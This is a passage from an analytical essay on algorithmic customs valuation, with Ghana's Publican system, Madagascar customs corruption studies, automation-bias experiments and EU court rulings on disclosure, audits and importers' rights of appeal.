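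The ministry also lists 20 shipments for which Publican's values far exceeded the declared ones, but this evidence is much weaker. Twelve of the shipments were clinker, and in nine of those Publican's value was between 1.9 and 2.2 times the declared value. Many clinker importers may be declaring about half of what they paid, or Publican's benchmark may be about twice the real price of bulk clinker. The benchmark could be that high if it relied on asking prices from websites, and a "web-price check" is among the stated grounds for most of the clinker entries. The proven fraud supports the first explanation for one importer. Bank records would show which explanation is right for the others, but the list contains only declared values, Publican's values and reasons for suspicion.

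In the list, the ministry gives the total gap of $17.2 million as "revenue at risk", though this is a difference in the value of goods. At a duty of 20%, the revenue would be about $3.4 million. The list does carry a note that the gap is not an assessed duty liability. Two resin entries, under different importers' letters, have the same declared and Publican values, so they may be one shipment counted twice.

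Many flagged importers may still be dishonest. In Graphic Online's *Customs valuation, publican AI, future of Ghanaian industry*, Daniel Twimasie reports that customs staff he interviewed for his doctoral research in 2024 estimated that a very high proportion of commercial declarations were inaccurate. They were describing their own workload, and he concedes that the figures are debatable. He adds that large importers have the resources and relationships to contest a valuation, while small ones face the full force of customs. If that is right, overcharging would fall mainly on the traders least likely to appeal, and a low number of appeals would be weak evidence of accuracy.

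### Data that would separate the explanations

The GRA probably holds most of the necessary records already.

| Possible reason for higher receipts | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Caught undervaluation | Increases supported by a bank record, a second invoice or an export declaration |
| Overcharging | Increases supported only by Publican's figure, with the results of appeals and any refunds |
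| Larger imports | Weight and number of consignments for each tariff code, compared with 2025 |
| Exchange rates | Receipts recalculated at a fixed rate |
| Reclassification and origin | Additional duty divided into changes of value, code and origin |

By July, Publican had analysed about 366,000 declarations and flagged 24% of them, or about 88,000. The number of flagged declarations that customs eventually accepted at the declared price would be especially useful. If customs raised the value in almost all of them, either nearly every flag was right or importers could seldom prove a low price. A breakdown of the evidence behind each increase would help to show which.

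The February pilot put Publican in Tema about a month before the other ports, so the GRA could estimate the system's effect on revenue by comparing the change in receipts at Tema with the change elsewhere. Exchange rates would have affected all the ports alike. One month is a short period, and Tema's trade differs from that of a land border, but this would still be better than comparing 2026 with 2025.

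Even a perfect estimate of the additional revenue would not show how much of it importers actually owed. To find out, the GRA would have to draw a random sample of flagged declarations, perhaps 500, and have auditors who don't work for the Secretariat or Truedare trace what each buyer paid. A second sample, from the declarations that Publican cleared, would show how much fraud it misses.

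## What officers do with a model's advice

Ghana's floor rule is based on suspicion of customs officers. That suspicion supports a better argument for making a model's valuations binding than Publican's revenue figures do, and the argument has three premises.

1. An officer who may choose the customs value can sell a low one, and can charge two importers different duty on the same shirts.
2. If the model only advises, a bribed officer can ignore it.
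3. An officer who can't go below the model's figure has nothing to sell, and nobody can bribe a rule.

People who want the figure to stay advisory assume that an officer who reviews it will notice when it is wrong. Researchers can test this assumption because it is about how officials behave.

### Valuation advice in Madagascar

Madagascar relies on customs for almost half of its tax revenue. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020), in *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, put a customs inspector's salary at about $11,000 a year, or 21 times GDP per person. A very senior civil servant told them that some inspectors also took more than $200,000 a year in informal payments. In their survey, only 23% of inspectors believed their colleagues acted with integrity, and 6% said customs punished unethical behaviour.

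So the first premise is sound, at least there. A floor might also help honest officers. Almost a third of the inspectors said traders regularly threatened them, and with a floor, an officer could tell a trader who threatened him that he isn't able to lower the value.

As in Ghana, though, a floor would still allow extortion. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* warns that pressure to reduce corruption can worsen extortion and unequal treatment, because inspectors can improve their enforcement record by targeting traders without political connections.

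Madagascar had also given its officers advice. GasyNet, a public-private partnership owned by the Swiss inspection group SGS, scores the risk of each import declaration. For about 6% of declarations, its specialists abroad also write a report proposing a price for every item, supported by market prices, similar transactions and information from offices in exporting countries. The inspector sees the report before assessing the duty but doesn't have to adopt its price. These reports cost about $250 each and involve human research, so they are probably better evidence than a benchmark average.

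GasyNet writes reports on suspicious declarations, so simply comparing declarations with and without a report would be misleading. Chalendard and colleagues instead used the variation between ports and months in the share of declarations with a given risk score that received a report. A declaration with a score of 8, for example, was more likely to get a report if GasyNet was reporting on many others with that score at the same port that month. This method (an instrumental variable) isolates the effect of the report only if the share doesn't influence officers in some other way, such as through their workload. The results barely changed when the researchers controlled for workload.

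They then ran a randomised trial over 14 weeks from October 2018. Each day, software picked 24 high-risk declarations. Customs' own risk unit had to write detailed comments on at least 18 of them, ideally with a price and a reference to earlier transactions. Other declarations, also chosen at random, carried only a notice that auditors would later review how the inspector had handled them. The trial results below are for declarations without a GasyNet report.

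| Effect on | GasyNet report | Detailed comments | Notice of later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations recorded as fraudulent | +21.7 points | +3.1 points | No significant change |
| Tax collected | +5.2% | +1% | No significant change |
| Time to assess | More than doubled | +27% | No significant change |

Without this help, inspectors recorded fraud in only about 3% of comparable declarations, so even the comments doubled the rate. Comments raised revenue only when they cited a price, a weight or an earlier transaction. Vaguer comments led to more scanning and longer waits. This suggests that officers need evidence about the goods, and that a bare warning such as "high risk" mostly delays importers.

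The second premise is that officers can ignore advice, and they largely did. In declarations that received a report, importers had stated values about 37% below the reported price, but the reports led inspectors to raise values by only about 5%. Inspectors raised values least when the most tax was at stake.

Suppose a report values the shirts at $8 a kilogram, twice the declared price. When importers had declared half the reported price, inspectors raised the value by about 22% on average if the potential tax was under $10,000, and by about 10% if it was higher. (The second consignment below is ten times the size of the usual one.)

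| Consignment | Duty as declared | Duty after a typical increase | Duty at the reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | $800 | $976 | $1,600 |
| 10,000 kg | $8,000 | $8,800 | $16,000 |

An honest officer has more reason to pursue the second importer, so Chalendard and colleagues see the pattern as evidence of corruption. Large buyers get better prices, which would justify a smaller increase, but the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the declared weight and the importer's identity.

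But they had no record of what importers really paid. They treated full use of the reported price as the ideal response and argued that errors in it were unlikely to be large enough to explain the gap. That may be right on average, but one of their footnotes gives reason to doubt it for single consignments. It compares four reference prices for the same small set of imports: GasyNet's, the risk unit's, other importers' and the exporting country's. The prices tended to rise and fall together, but most of the correlations were below 0.5. Two officers bound to different reference prices could therefore charge quite different duty on the same goods.

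Neither the reports nor the comments were binding, so the study can't show what a floor would have done. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes a trial in another field that compared replacing officials' discretion with supporting it. At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, managers normally decide which analyst gets which case. When an algorithm assigned the cases instead, the share completed on time fell by 5 percentage points. When the agency left a case's handling to its staff but suggested a completion date, the share rose by about 4 points. Managers presumably had information about their analysts that the algorithm lacked. The trial measured speed, and managers weren't being bribed to delay cases, so it is a weak guide to a corrupt port. But it does show that taking away discretion can slow work even when the replacement is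 neutral.

### Who controls the computer

At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, customs software already made one decision by rule. It was supposed to assign each new declaration to the active inspector with the fewest pending, so that brokers (the agents who file declarations for importers) couldn't choose a friendly inspector. More than 100 countries use the same software.

Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, tested whether the port followed this rule. Under it, an inspector who handles 6% of all declarations should handle about 6% of each broker's. Their measure is the difference:

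excess share = inspector's share of one broker's declarations − inspector's share of all declarations

If a broker files 200 declarations, random assignment would give this inspector about 12 of them, or 6%. If she gets 60, her share is 30% and the excess is 24 percentage points. The researchers simulated random assignment thousands of times and counted only inspector-broker pairings that were very unlikely to occur by chance. These pairings covered about 10% of the 45,058 declarations from January 2015 to November 2017.

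The steered declarations carried higher tax rates and risk scores, and lower declared prices. Even so, the chosen inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to find fraud. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that these declarations would have yielded 26% more tax without the scheme, and that the port's total revenue would have been 3% higher. These estimates cover only this scheme, so they leave out any deal between an importer and an inspector whom the computer had assigned without manipulation.

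The researchers didn't observe any bribes. But neither familiarity between brokers and inspectors, nor busy periods, nor specialisation by product explained the results, and the port manager admitted that manipulation was common. Most of the steering happened inside the IT system. An outside auditor noticed long queues outside the IT chief's office, and that somebody was using the administrator account several times a day, when a few times a year is normal. The port manager could also reassign declarations by hand, supposedly to cover for absent staff, and his changes made the steering worse.

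In November 2017, customs handed the assignment to GasyNet, which used its own software. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but they came back about four months later. IT staff had found a way to switch off the message that told GasyNet a new declaration had arrived, and they used it to keep 1,275 of 17,736 declarations (7.2%) out of the random draw. GasyNet exposed this by comparing its own list of declarations with the list of those that had cleared customs.

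The third premise is therefore too simple. Nobody bribed the rule, but people did bribe, or so it appears, the staff who ran it. A valuation model has many more inputs than an assignment rule. With a floor of $10 a kilogram, an importer who wants to pay $800 on the shirts can do it in several ways:

- have the system record 400 kg instead of 1,000 kg;
- have somebody file them under a code with the same duty rate and a $4 benchmark;
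- pay for the declaration never to reach the model, and have a friendly officer accept $4.

This isn't an argument for leaving officers alone, because a price floor that pushes fraud from prices to weights makes it easier to catch. An inspector can discover a false weight with a scale, but can't see a false price by looking in the container. Someone honest still has to weigh the shirts, though. A corrupt administrator can also affect every declaration in the port, while a corrupt inspector can affect only those on one desk.

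The port's revenue statistics did not reveal the scheme. The steering brought the most valuable cargo to the inspectors most involved, so they collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues and would have seemed the best in the port to anyone ranking inspectors by revenue.

### Whether officers catch the model's mistakes

The argument that a model's figure should only inform the officer depends on officers accepting the figure when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

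Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. Participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers, and were told that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. They didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert in the first experiment, with 605 participants, or in the second, with 904.

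The second experiment also varied the ethnic background of the teacher with the poor prediction. Participants were more likely to accept the prediction, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert, when that teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and no selective adherence either. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more careful.

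The experiments offer limited reassurance because they compared an algorithm's advice with an expert's, so people who relied too heavily on both would have shown no automation bias. Unlike officers in Ghana, the participants also had no superior who would discipline them for disagreeing.

Dutch police officers showed a related habit in *‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen. Given recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, they trusted and followed those that matched their own professional intuition. Explanations made no difference to their trust, whereas Brazil's customs officers became more receptive to SISAM once it gave reasons. The two findings may be compatible, because a reason that officers can check against the cargo is useful even if they don't trust the system.

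A customs officer who thinks that small traders cheat will believe a $10 benchmark when a small trader declares $4, but look for reasons to doubt it when a well-known retailer declares the same. The invented threshold described earlier flagged 2,200 importers, 800 of them honest. Suppose half of those 800 are small traders, and officers correct the model for 70% of the large firms but only 30% of the small ones.

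| Honest importers flagged | Corrected | Overcharged |
|---|---|---|
| 400 large firms | 280 | 120 |
| 400 small traders | 120 | 280 |
| Total | 400 | 400 |

Officers have corrected half of the model's mistakes, but small traders bear 70% of the overcharging. An agency that publishes only its overall override rate would not find out who is being overcharged.

Officials also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. In both groups, people were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The 9% is 143 out of 1,592, which seems to include trials where the advice was correct, so the rate among people who received incorrect advice would then be higher. The cadets' background didn't seem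 to remove their reluctance to accept correct advice, and customs training might not either.

Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* reports similar findings from interviews with public officials about their use of algorithmic tools. Most combined the tools with their own judgment, some ignored them, and few simply deferred to them. However, people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they do whatever the computer suggests.

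The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Exposure may explain part of the variation. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models decision-makers whose response to a score depends on how often they see one, how busy they are and how much they trust it. If that is right, it would be risky to generalise from inspectors who received a researched report on 6% of declarations to officers who see a computed figure on every one.

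According to research reviewed in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people often expect near-perfect performance from algorithms and quickly lose trust in them after an error. A few absurd values for second-hand engines could therefore lead officers to disregard a model's good advice about other goods, such as clinker.

A customs agency could measure how much its officers depend on the model without knowing any true prices. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, tests only whether a different score leads to a different decision about the same applicant, not whether the score or the reviewer is right. For the shirts, the earlier calculation gave a threshold of $5 if every member state counts equally and $3.90 if the large importers count for more. The agency could randomly assign officers to two groups and give both the same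 file, one with the $5 threshold and the other with $3.90. If the $5 group charged more duty on average, the importer's duty would depend on a statistician's arbitrary choice of weighting.

### What an override costs the officer

These experiments mostly leave out pay and promotion. In a customs agency, superiors can see the revenue an officer gives up by lowering a value, but only the importer notices the loss when an officer wrongly keeps a high one.

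Revenue targets make this worse. Inspectors in Madagascar received 5 to 20% of the fines they issued. An inspector who checked the shirts thoroughly and confirmed the $4 price would earn nothing extra, but one who raised the value and imposed a $1,000 fine would earn $50 to $200. At Toamasina, customs also judged inspectors partly on how many declarations they found fraudulent among those with a GasyNet report, so an inspector who showed that a report was wrong would look worse.

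Bonuses like these didn't stop inspectors from being lenient with the largest consignments. On the 10,000 kg of shirts, the importer saves $7,200 if the inspector makes only the typical increase, which is more than enough to fund a bribe larger than any bonus. A small trader can't offer a bribe that matches the bonus. The same inspector may therefore have a reason to overcharge the small importer and undercharge the large one.

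Many agencies require officers to explain in writing why they departed from a recommendation. This forces a bribed officer to invent a story that an auditor can check. But if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes half an hour, correcting the model for the 800 honest importers would take 400 hours. Madagascar's trial suggests how officers might respond. Customs reminded inspectors that they needed a formal justification, signed by the port manager, if they didn't scan goods marked for physical inspection. Inspectors scanned more on declarations that carried a notice of later review, but they didn't find more fraud or collect more tax. Chalendard and colleagues call this "box-ticking behavior", though they add that strikes and an election had weakened the threat of punishment.

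The obvious remedy is to require a reason in both cases. An officer should have to name the comparable shirts when charging duty on $10 and the bank transfer when accepting $4.

A rule that allows only upward changes goes further, because it stops a good officer from lowering the model's figure when the true price is below it. The three invented importers from the earlier example paid $4, $7 and $15 a kilogram, declared $4, $4 and $9, and owe $5,200 in total. The model's figure is $10 for each. The table assumes that the honest officer discovers every true price and that the bribed officer charges as little as the rule allows.

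| Rule | Honest officer collects | Bribed officer collects |
|---|---|---|
| The figure is advice | $5,200 | $3,400 |
| The officer may only raise it | $7,000 | $6,000 |
| The officer may not change it | $6,000 | $6,000 |

The second column shows the case for a floor, which limits the loss from a bribe. A ministry with many corrupt officers might reasonably care about that most. But under the floor even the bribed officer collects more in total than the three importers owe. The clearance buyer pays $2,000 instead of $800, while the importer of designer shirts pays $2,000 instead of $3,000. A treasury that looked only at the total would think the rule was working very well, especially with the honest officer, who has to issue two of the three bills knowing they are too high.

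### Overrides that someone checks

An agency can let officers go below the model's figure and check what they do, rather than making the figure a floor or leaving officers unchecked. The Madagascar studies didn't compare these rules, but they suggest where each would fail.

| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second officer approves lower values | A bribe to one officer | Overcharging, and bribes to both |
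| Written reasons for lower values only | Favours without evidence | Overcharging |
| Written reasons for any departure | Favours and extortion without evidence | Wrong figures that officers simply adopt |
| Random audit of all outcomes | Errors in both directions | Declarations that never reached the model |

Requiring a second officer's approval protects less against corruption than it seems to. If three officers in ten took bribes and the agency picked the reviewer at random, both officers would be corrupt in only about 9% of cases. But that figure assumes that corrupt officers don't know one another and that nobody tampers with the choice of reviewer, and neither was true in Toamasina.

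Random audits are the only rule in the table that would reveal how often officers adopt a wrong figure. The auditors could trace payments as suggested for Ghana, but they would need separate samples of values that officers lowered, values they raised, figures they adopted and declared prices that the model passed. If they checked only lowered values, as an anti-corruption unit naturally would, officers would soon learn that it is safest never to lower a value.

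Auditors depend on what the system records. At Toamasina, the IT system kept no log of which inspectors were connected at a given time or exactly when it assigned each declaration, so Chalendard and colleagues had to use statistics to infer that declarations were being steered to particular inspectors. For valuation, the record should include the model's figure and version, every change to weight, description or tariff code, the evidence the officer relied on, and the names of everyone who handled the file. It would also help if officers entered a provisional value before seeing the model's, so that auditors could tell whether an officer had reached a similar value independently or deferred to the model.

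Somebody outside the IT department should keep a copy of this record and compare it every day with the list of goods released. The comparison takes little work, and it exposed the withheld declarations.

None of this deters anyone unless a discovered bribe costs more than it brings in. If auditors examine a share *q* of declarations and always detect a bribe, an officer facing a penalty *F* loses by accepting a bribe *b* when

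*q* × *F* > *b*

The importer who paid $7 for plain shirts and declared $4 saves $600, so it would make no sense to offer an inspector a larger bribe. If auditors examine 5% of declarations, a penalty of more than $12,000, roughly a year's salary for an inspector in Madagascar, would be enough to deter the inspector from accepting. On a consignment ten times as large, the importer saves $6,000, and the same penalty deters the inspector only if auditors examine more than half of such consignments. Audits should therefore concentrate on the declarations with the most tax at stake, where Madagascar's inspectors made the least use of advice.

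The penalty also has to be real. Toamasina's inspectors worked under individual performance contracts, and the World Bank reports that the continual data monitoring that came with them helped detect corrupt individuals and practices. But where only 6% of inspectors believe that customs punishes misconduct, *F* is close to zero, and no audit rate will make up for that.

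## Reasons, secrecy and the importer's chance to reply

Audits may show how often officers make mistakes, but usually long after the shirt importer has received a bill for $2,000. Until then, the importer is best placed to catch a mistake, because nobody else involved knows the shirts and the supplier as well. But the importer can use that knowledge only if customs explains how it arrived at the bill.

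### A sample statement of reasons

An importer who wants to contest a figure needs to know which data customs used, what method it applied, why it rejected the invoice and what evidence would change the result. A bill that lists only the declared value, the system's value and the duty leaves out all four.

Suppose the invoice for the shirts shows $4,000, but the bank records cover only part of it because the importer paid the rest in cash. A proper statement of reasons might read as follows.

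> Your declared price of $4 a kilogram is 60% below the average of $10 in our database for this tariff code, so we asked you for proof of payment. Your bank records show a transfer of $2,500. You told us that you paid the other $1,500 in cash, but you sent no receipt, and we still doubt that $4,000 was the whole price. We found no accepted sale of identical shirts, but we found two of similar ones. Wholesalers bought both lots, each about a tonne of plain cotton shirts from the same country, within 45 days of your purchase. We had accepted $6 a kilogram for one lot and $7 for the other, and must use the lower price. The customs value is therefore $6,000 and the duty is $1,200. A receipt for the cash, or the supplier's own record of it, could restore your declared price. Evidence that your shirts are of lower quality than the similar ones could lead us to drop the comparison. You may appeal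 against this decision, first to customs and then to a court.

The $10 average appears only as the reason for asking a question. The importer can dispute everything else point by point, for example by replying that the $6 shirts carried a brand name. To charge duty on $10, an officer would have to write in paragraph 3 that the figure is an average of all shirts under the code, including designer ones, and that no particular sale supports it, and few officers would be comfortable signing that.

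A program could print thousands of such statements, and the obvious danger is that they would consist of stock paragraphs that fit every case. A simple check is whether paragraph 2 would be false if customs sent it to a different importer. "The documents were insufficient" fails this check because it could be true of almost any importer.

### The bicycles in *LS Customs Services*

EU law already requires much of this. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Valsts ieņēmumu dienests v "LS Customs Services", SIA* (2017). In June 2011 a Latvian company declared goods in transit from China to Russia. They were children's bicycles and spare parts, according to the Supreme Court of Latvia (2018), and the customs post where they were due never reported their arrival. The Latvian revenue authority concluded that somebody had unlawfully removed them from customs supervision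 and billed the company for customs duty, anti-dumping duty and VAT.

The authority used the fallback method. It said the transaction value was unavailable because the sale was for export to Russia, and that it had no information for the four methods in between. The judges agreed about the transaction value, since a price for the Russian market may differ from a price for the EU. But they held that customs must state in its decision why it set aside each earlier method, and must give the data behind the value it chose. The trader needs this to decide whether it is worth going to court, and the court needs it to review the decision.

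The judges also said that before customs claims to have no information, it must consult all the sources and databases available to it and let the trader contribute whatever might help. It doesn't have to ask the producer, or explain why it didn't use methods further down the list than the one it chose. The sample statement can therefore stop at similar goods without discussing resale prices.

The duty to search for comparable sales still applies when an agency has its own valuation model. A national database that can produce a $10 average for shirts also holds the individual declarations behind it. An officer who used the average without searching those declarations would have trouble claiming that no comparable sale was available.

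The Court of Justice let each member state decide what happens when the reasons are missing, and whether customs may supply them later in court, provided that national rules don't undermine the trader's rights in practice. In January 2018 the Supreme Court of Latvia upheld the annulment of the bill, without anyone having to show that customs' figure was too high, and said the gaps could not be repaired during the trial. The company had had no adequate chance to offer information for other methods or to object to the calculation, and it couldn't tell which goods customs had compared with the bicycles.

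A more lenient court might let customs give its reasons at trial. That would keep correct bills from being overturned because of bad paperwork, but the trader would have to decide whether to sue before knowing the case against it.

### The importer's own earlier prices

The extent of the search came up again in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *FAWKES Kft. v Nemzeti Adó- és Vámhivatal Fellebbviteli Igazgatósága* (2022). Fawkes imported Chinese textiles into Hungary in 2012. According to the accounting firm EY's *European Court of Justice rules on use of statistical data* (2022), Hungarian customs thought the declared values were too low and replaced them with values for similar goods. It took these from its national database for the 45 days before and 45 days after clearance, and left out Fawkes's other imports.

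Fawkes argued that customs should have looked at a longer period, at the databases of the European Commission, OLAF and Eurostat, and at Fawkes's own unchallenged imports. The judges rejected most of this and held that customs may rely on its national database and on 90 days of data if they contain enough to determine the value. Customs has to ask for data held elsewhere only if they don't.

The judges were more demanding about the company's own imports. Customs may leave out earlier imports into the same country only if it also disputes their values. It may also leave out imports into other member states, but must say why.

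Suppose customs had accepted $4.20 a kilogram for a similar consignment from the shirt importer a month earlier. Since the lowest matching price applies, counting that sale would reduce the duty from $1,200 to $840. A database that automatically discards very low prices as outliers would drop the sale, and the importer would never find out. After *FAWKES*, customs must either use the sale or challenge it openly. But if the importer points to it, customs might bill them for more duty on the earlier consignment instead of reducing the duty on this one, because the customs code that applied at the time normally allowed three years to claim unpaid duty.

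### What secrecy protects

Customs agencies have a good reason not to publish their thresholds. If importers know that customs questions shirts declared below $5 a kilogram, one who paid $7 can declare $5.01, pay $1,002 in duty and save $398 without attracting attention. An importer who has to guess must either declare a safer price or risk an inspection.

The sales data behind a model's figure also contains other traders' secrets. Article 10 of the WTO Customs Valuation Agreement requires customs to keep information confidential if a trader supplied it on that basis for valuation, except where court proceedings require disclosure. A list of comparable shirt sales would reveal what competitors pay their suppliers. Customs can remove the names, but that won't help much if only two firms buy from the factory.

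Secrecy does little harm while the threshold is only used to select consignments for checks. The importer has to produce documents, but can prove it paid $4 a kilogram without knowing whether the cutoff was $5 or $5.50. Once the threshold becomes the customs value, hiding it is mostly futile. An importer billed on a value of $5,000 for 1,000 kg of shirts can work out that customs used $5 a kilogram. Customs can then hide only how it arrived at $5, which is the information the importer most needs and would be of least use to an evader.

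In the EU even this is only partly secret. Published descriptions explain how the lowest acceptable price (LAP) is calculated, and Eurostat's trade totals are public. A smuggling ring with a competent statistician could therefore estimate many LAPs fairly well, though a trader with one consignment of leftover shirts probably could not.

### The exception in *Keladis*

The Greek court in *Keladis*, the 2026 case in which customs had used a LAP as the value of Turkish textiles, was worried about this. In its first question, set out in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Dioikitiko Protodikeio Thessalonikis* (2024), it asked in part whether figures from OLAF's information system are accessible to all economic operators, as it understood *FAWKES* to require.

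The Court of Justice repeated that customs must give clear reasons for setting aside the earlier methods and must disclose the data behind the value. It also held that a statement of reasons cannot include confidential information from a database for detecting fraud. Baker McKenzie attributes this to the risk of revealing how the detection works. Together, the two rules would prevent customs from using a confidential figure to set a value, because customs would have to disclose the figure but would not be allowed to.

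The judges avoided that result with an exception. When customs uses a LAP under the fallback method, it may disclose that LAP on an ad hoc and limited basis, for instance to protect the EU's financial interests against fraud. The exception relaxes the confidentiality of the database but doesn't change the duty to give reasons, so "limited" doesn't permit a revenue authority to give thin reasons. An agency that refuses to disclose the LAP at all therefore can't charge duty on it.

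How much customs must disclose beyond the number is less clear. An importer who learns only that the LAP for shirts is $5 can't know that weighting the member states by their imports would have produced $3.90, which is below the declared price. Disclosing the tariff code, the country of origin, the months covered and the steps of the calculation would give the importer something specific to challenge, and would tell a smuggler little that isn't already published. Biermasz notes that the tool was meant as a risk profile. Confidentiality suited that purpose, but there is no good reason to keep everything confidential once the tool sets the customs value.

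### Replying to a figure with a hidden basis

Whether an importer can answer a secret calculation depends on what the importer wants to say.

| The importer's reply | What customs must have disclosed |
|---|---|
| "I paid $4 a kilogram, and here are the bank records." | That it doubts the price |
| "You recorded 400 kg too little." | The details it entered for this consignment |
| "Your average includes designer shirts." | The goods behind the average |
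| "Prices fell by a quarter before I bought." | The period the data cover |
| "You left out my last consignment." | The sales it used, and those it excluded |

The best argument for tolerating some secrecy is that a fully documented importer can win with the reply in the top row without seeing the model, if customs accepts the bank records. This argument fails for honest traders with incomplete papers, such as the 200 in the earlier example of 10,000 consignments. Customs has already rejected their declared prices, so their only remaining protection is to show that the replacement figure is wrong.

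The argument also fails under a floor rule, where proof of the $4 payment makes no difference to the officer. The importer can then challenge only the figure, and needs everything in the table except the first row to do so.

### Two rulings on the black box

The Dutch Supreme Court faced the same problem outside customs law on 17 August 2018, in a dispute over the value of a home. Dutch municipalities value homes for tax largely by automated comparison with recent sales, and a taxpayer wanted to see the basis for the figure. The court held that if an automated process produces all or part of a decision, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions in that process transparent and open to checking. Otherwise the process is a "black box" to the taxpayer, who is then not on an equal footing with the authority.

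The words "all or part" cover a decision that an officer signs, so a customs agency following this ruling couldn't withhold the basis of the $10 average just because a human had approved the bill. For a LAP, the choices would include halving the average, the data would be the monthly import figures, and one assumption would be that value rises in proportion to quantity.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered the right to an explanation under the GDPR. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to meaningful information about the logic of the check. The company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, which personal data it used and how. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet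 this requirement. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

For the shirts, this kind of explanation might read, "If your declaration had described the shirts as unbranded, the estimate would have been $6.50 instead of $10." The importer would know at once to send a photograph of the labels. Under the Dutch approach, the importer would receive the underlying sales and have to find the mistake in them, which could require a statistician. But the Austrian kind of explanation can accurately describe a bad model. The importer would learn that a brand name adds $3.50 a kilogram without learning that the estimate for branded shirts came from three consignments of designer shirts. An importer contesting duty therefore needs both the explanation and the underlying sales.

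The rulings also protect different people. The right in the Austrian case, like the one in Article 22, belongs to natural persons, so a company importing shirts can't invoke it. The Dutch judges were concerned with equality between the parties to a dispute, which matters just as much to a company.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court of Justice rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This procedure would be sensible wherever a private supplier's model influences customs values. It would be better than simply refusing on grounds of commercial confidentiality, as Ghana's revenue authority did when asked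 for its contract with Publican's supplier.

A judge who sees the material without the importer can check whether the software did what customs claims, but is unlikely to recognise that item 14 on a list of "plain cotton shirts" is an expensive Italian brand. The importer might see it immediately. Closed review therefore suits source code and the rules that trigger inspections better than the descriptions and prices of the goods compared.

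### Who has to prove what

The importer holds the contract and the bank records, so it is reasonable to make the importer prove what it paid. By the same argument, customs should have to justify a replacement value, because it holds the database. *LS Customs Services* gives some support to this by requiring customs to search with due care and state its data. If the calculation is secret, the burden shifts back to the importer, because customs need only announce $10 and the importer must disprove that figure without being able to examine how it was reached.

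This becomes more serious when punishment depends on the figure. In November 2024 the court of appeal in Liège referred a case to the Court of Justice. Belgian customs had used a European statistical database to value goods it thought importers had undervalued. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Cour d'appel de Liège* (2025), the fine under Belgian law is between five and ten times the evaded duty, which customs had also calculated from statistics. The Belgian judges asked whether making defendants answer statistical data in criminal proceedings is compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They also asked whether this way of valuing goods complies with EU valuation rules, and stated as a premise that data used under the fallback method must be neither aggregated nor confidential.

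For the shirts, the choice of statistic would decide the punishment.

| Value that customs uses | Supposedly evaded duty | Fine at five to ten times the duty |
|---|---|---|
| $5 (LAP) | $200 | $1,000 to $2,000 |
| $10 (average) | $1,200 | $6,000 to $12,000 |

Neither figure is evidence that this importer evaded anything. A statistical value may be acceptable for completing a tax bill when nothing better exists, because a bill must state an amount. That reason doesn't apply in court, since a court does not have to convict anyone. If bank records show a hidden payment of $3 a kilogram, the evaded duty is $600, and the fine can start from that amount.

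### When paying is cheaper than appealing

An importer with good arguments may still give up if the goods stay in the port. Let *w* be the chance of winning, *D* the disputed duty, *L* the cost of preparing the appeal, *s* the daily storage charge and *t* the number of days until a decision. Appealing is worthwhile only if

*w* × *D* > *L* + *s* × *t*

With $1,200 in dispute, a 75% chance of winning, $300 in costs and storage at $40 a day, the importer should give up if the decision will take more than 15 days. Even an importer who was certain to win would lose money by waiting 23 days. These figures leave out the value the shirts lose as the season passes and any cancelled orders. For a consignment of 100 kg, the disputed duty is only $120, so a $300 appeal would lose money even if it were heard the same day.

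Article 13 of the WTO agreement removes the storage charge from this calculation by letting the importer collect the goods against a guarantee, such as a deposit or a bank surety. If the shirt importer deposits the disputed $1,200 and the cost of capital is 12%, the deposit costs $144 a year. With the same chance of winning, the appeal would be worthwhile if it took less than about four years.

The article applies only while customs is still determining the value. If software issues a final value of $10 within minutes, there is no delayed determination for the guarantee to cover, and the importer could be worse off than with a slower decision. An agency can avoid this by treating the model's figure as provisional until the importer has had time to reply.

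The model may also determine how much the importer has to deposit as a guarantee. Under the old EU customs code, if customs couldn't establish the exact debt, it set a compulsory guarantee at the highest amount it estimated might fall due. If it thought the shirts could be worth as much as $15 a kilogram, the guarantee would be $3,000, compared with a declared duty of $800. The guarantee doesn't cap the eventual bill. In *LS Customs Services*, the Court of Justice of the European Union said a trader can't claim a legitimate expectation that the debt will equal the guarantee.

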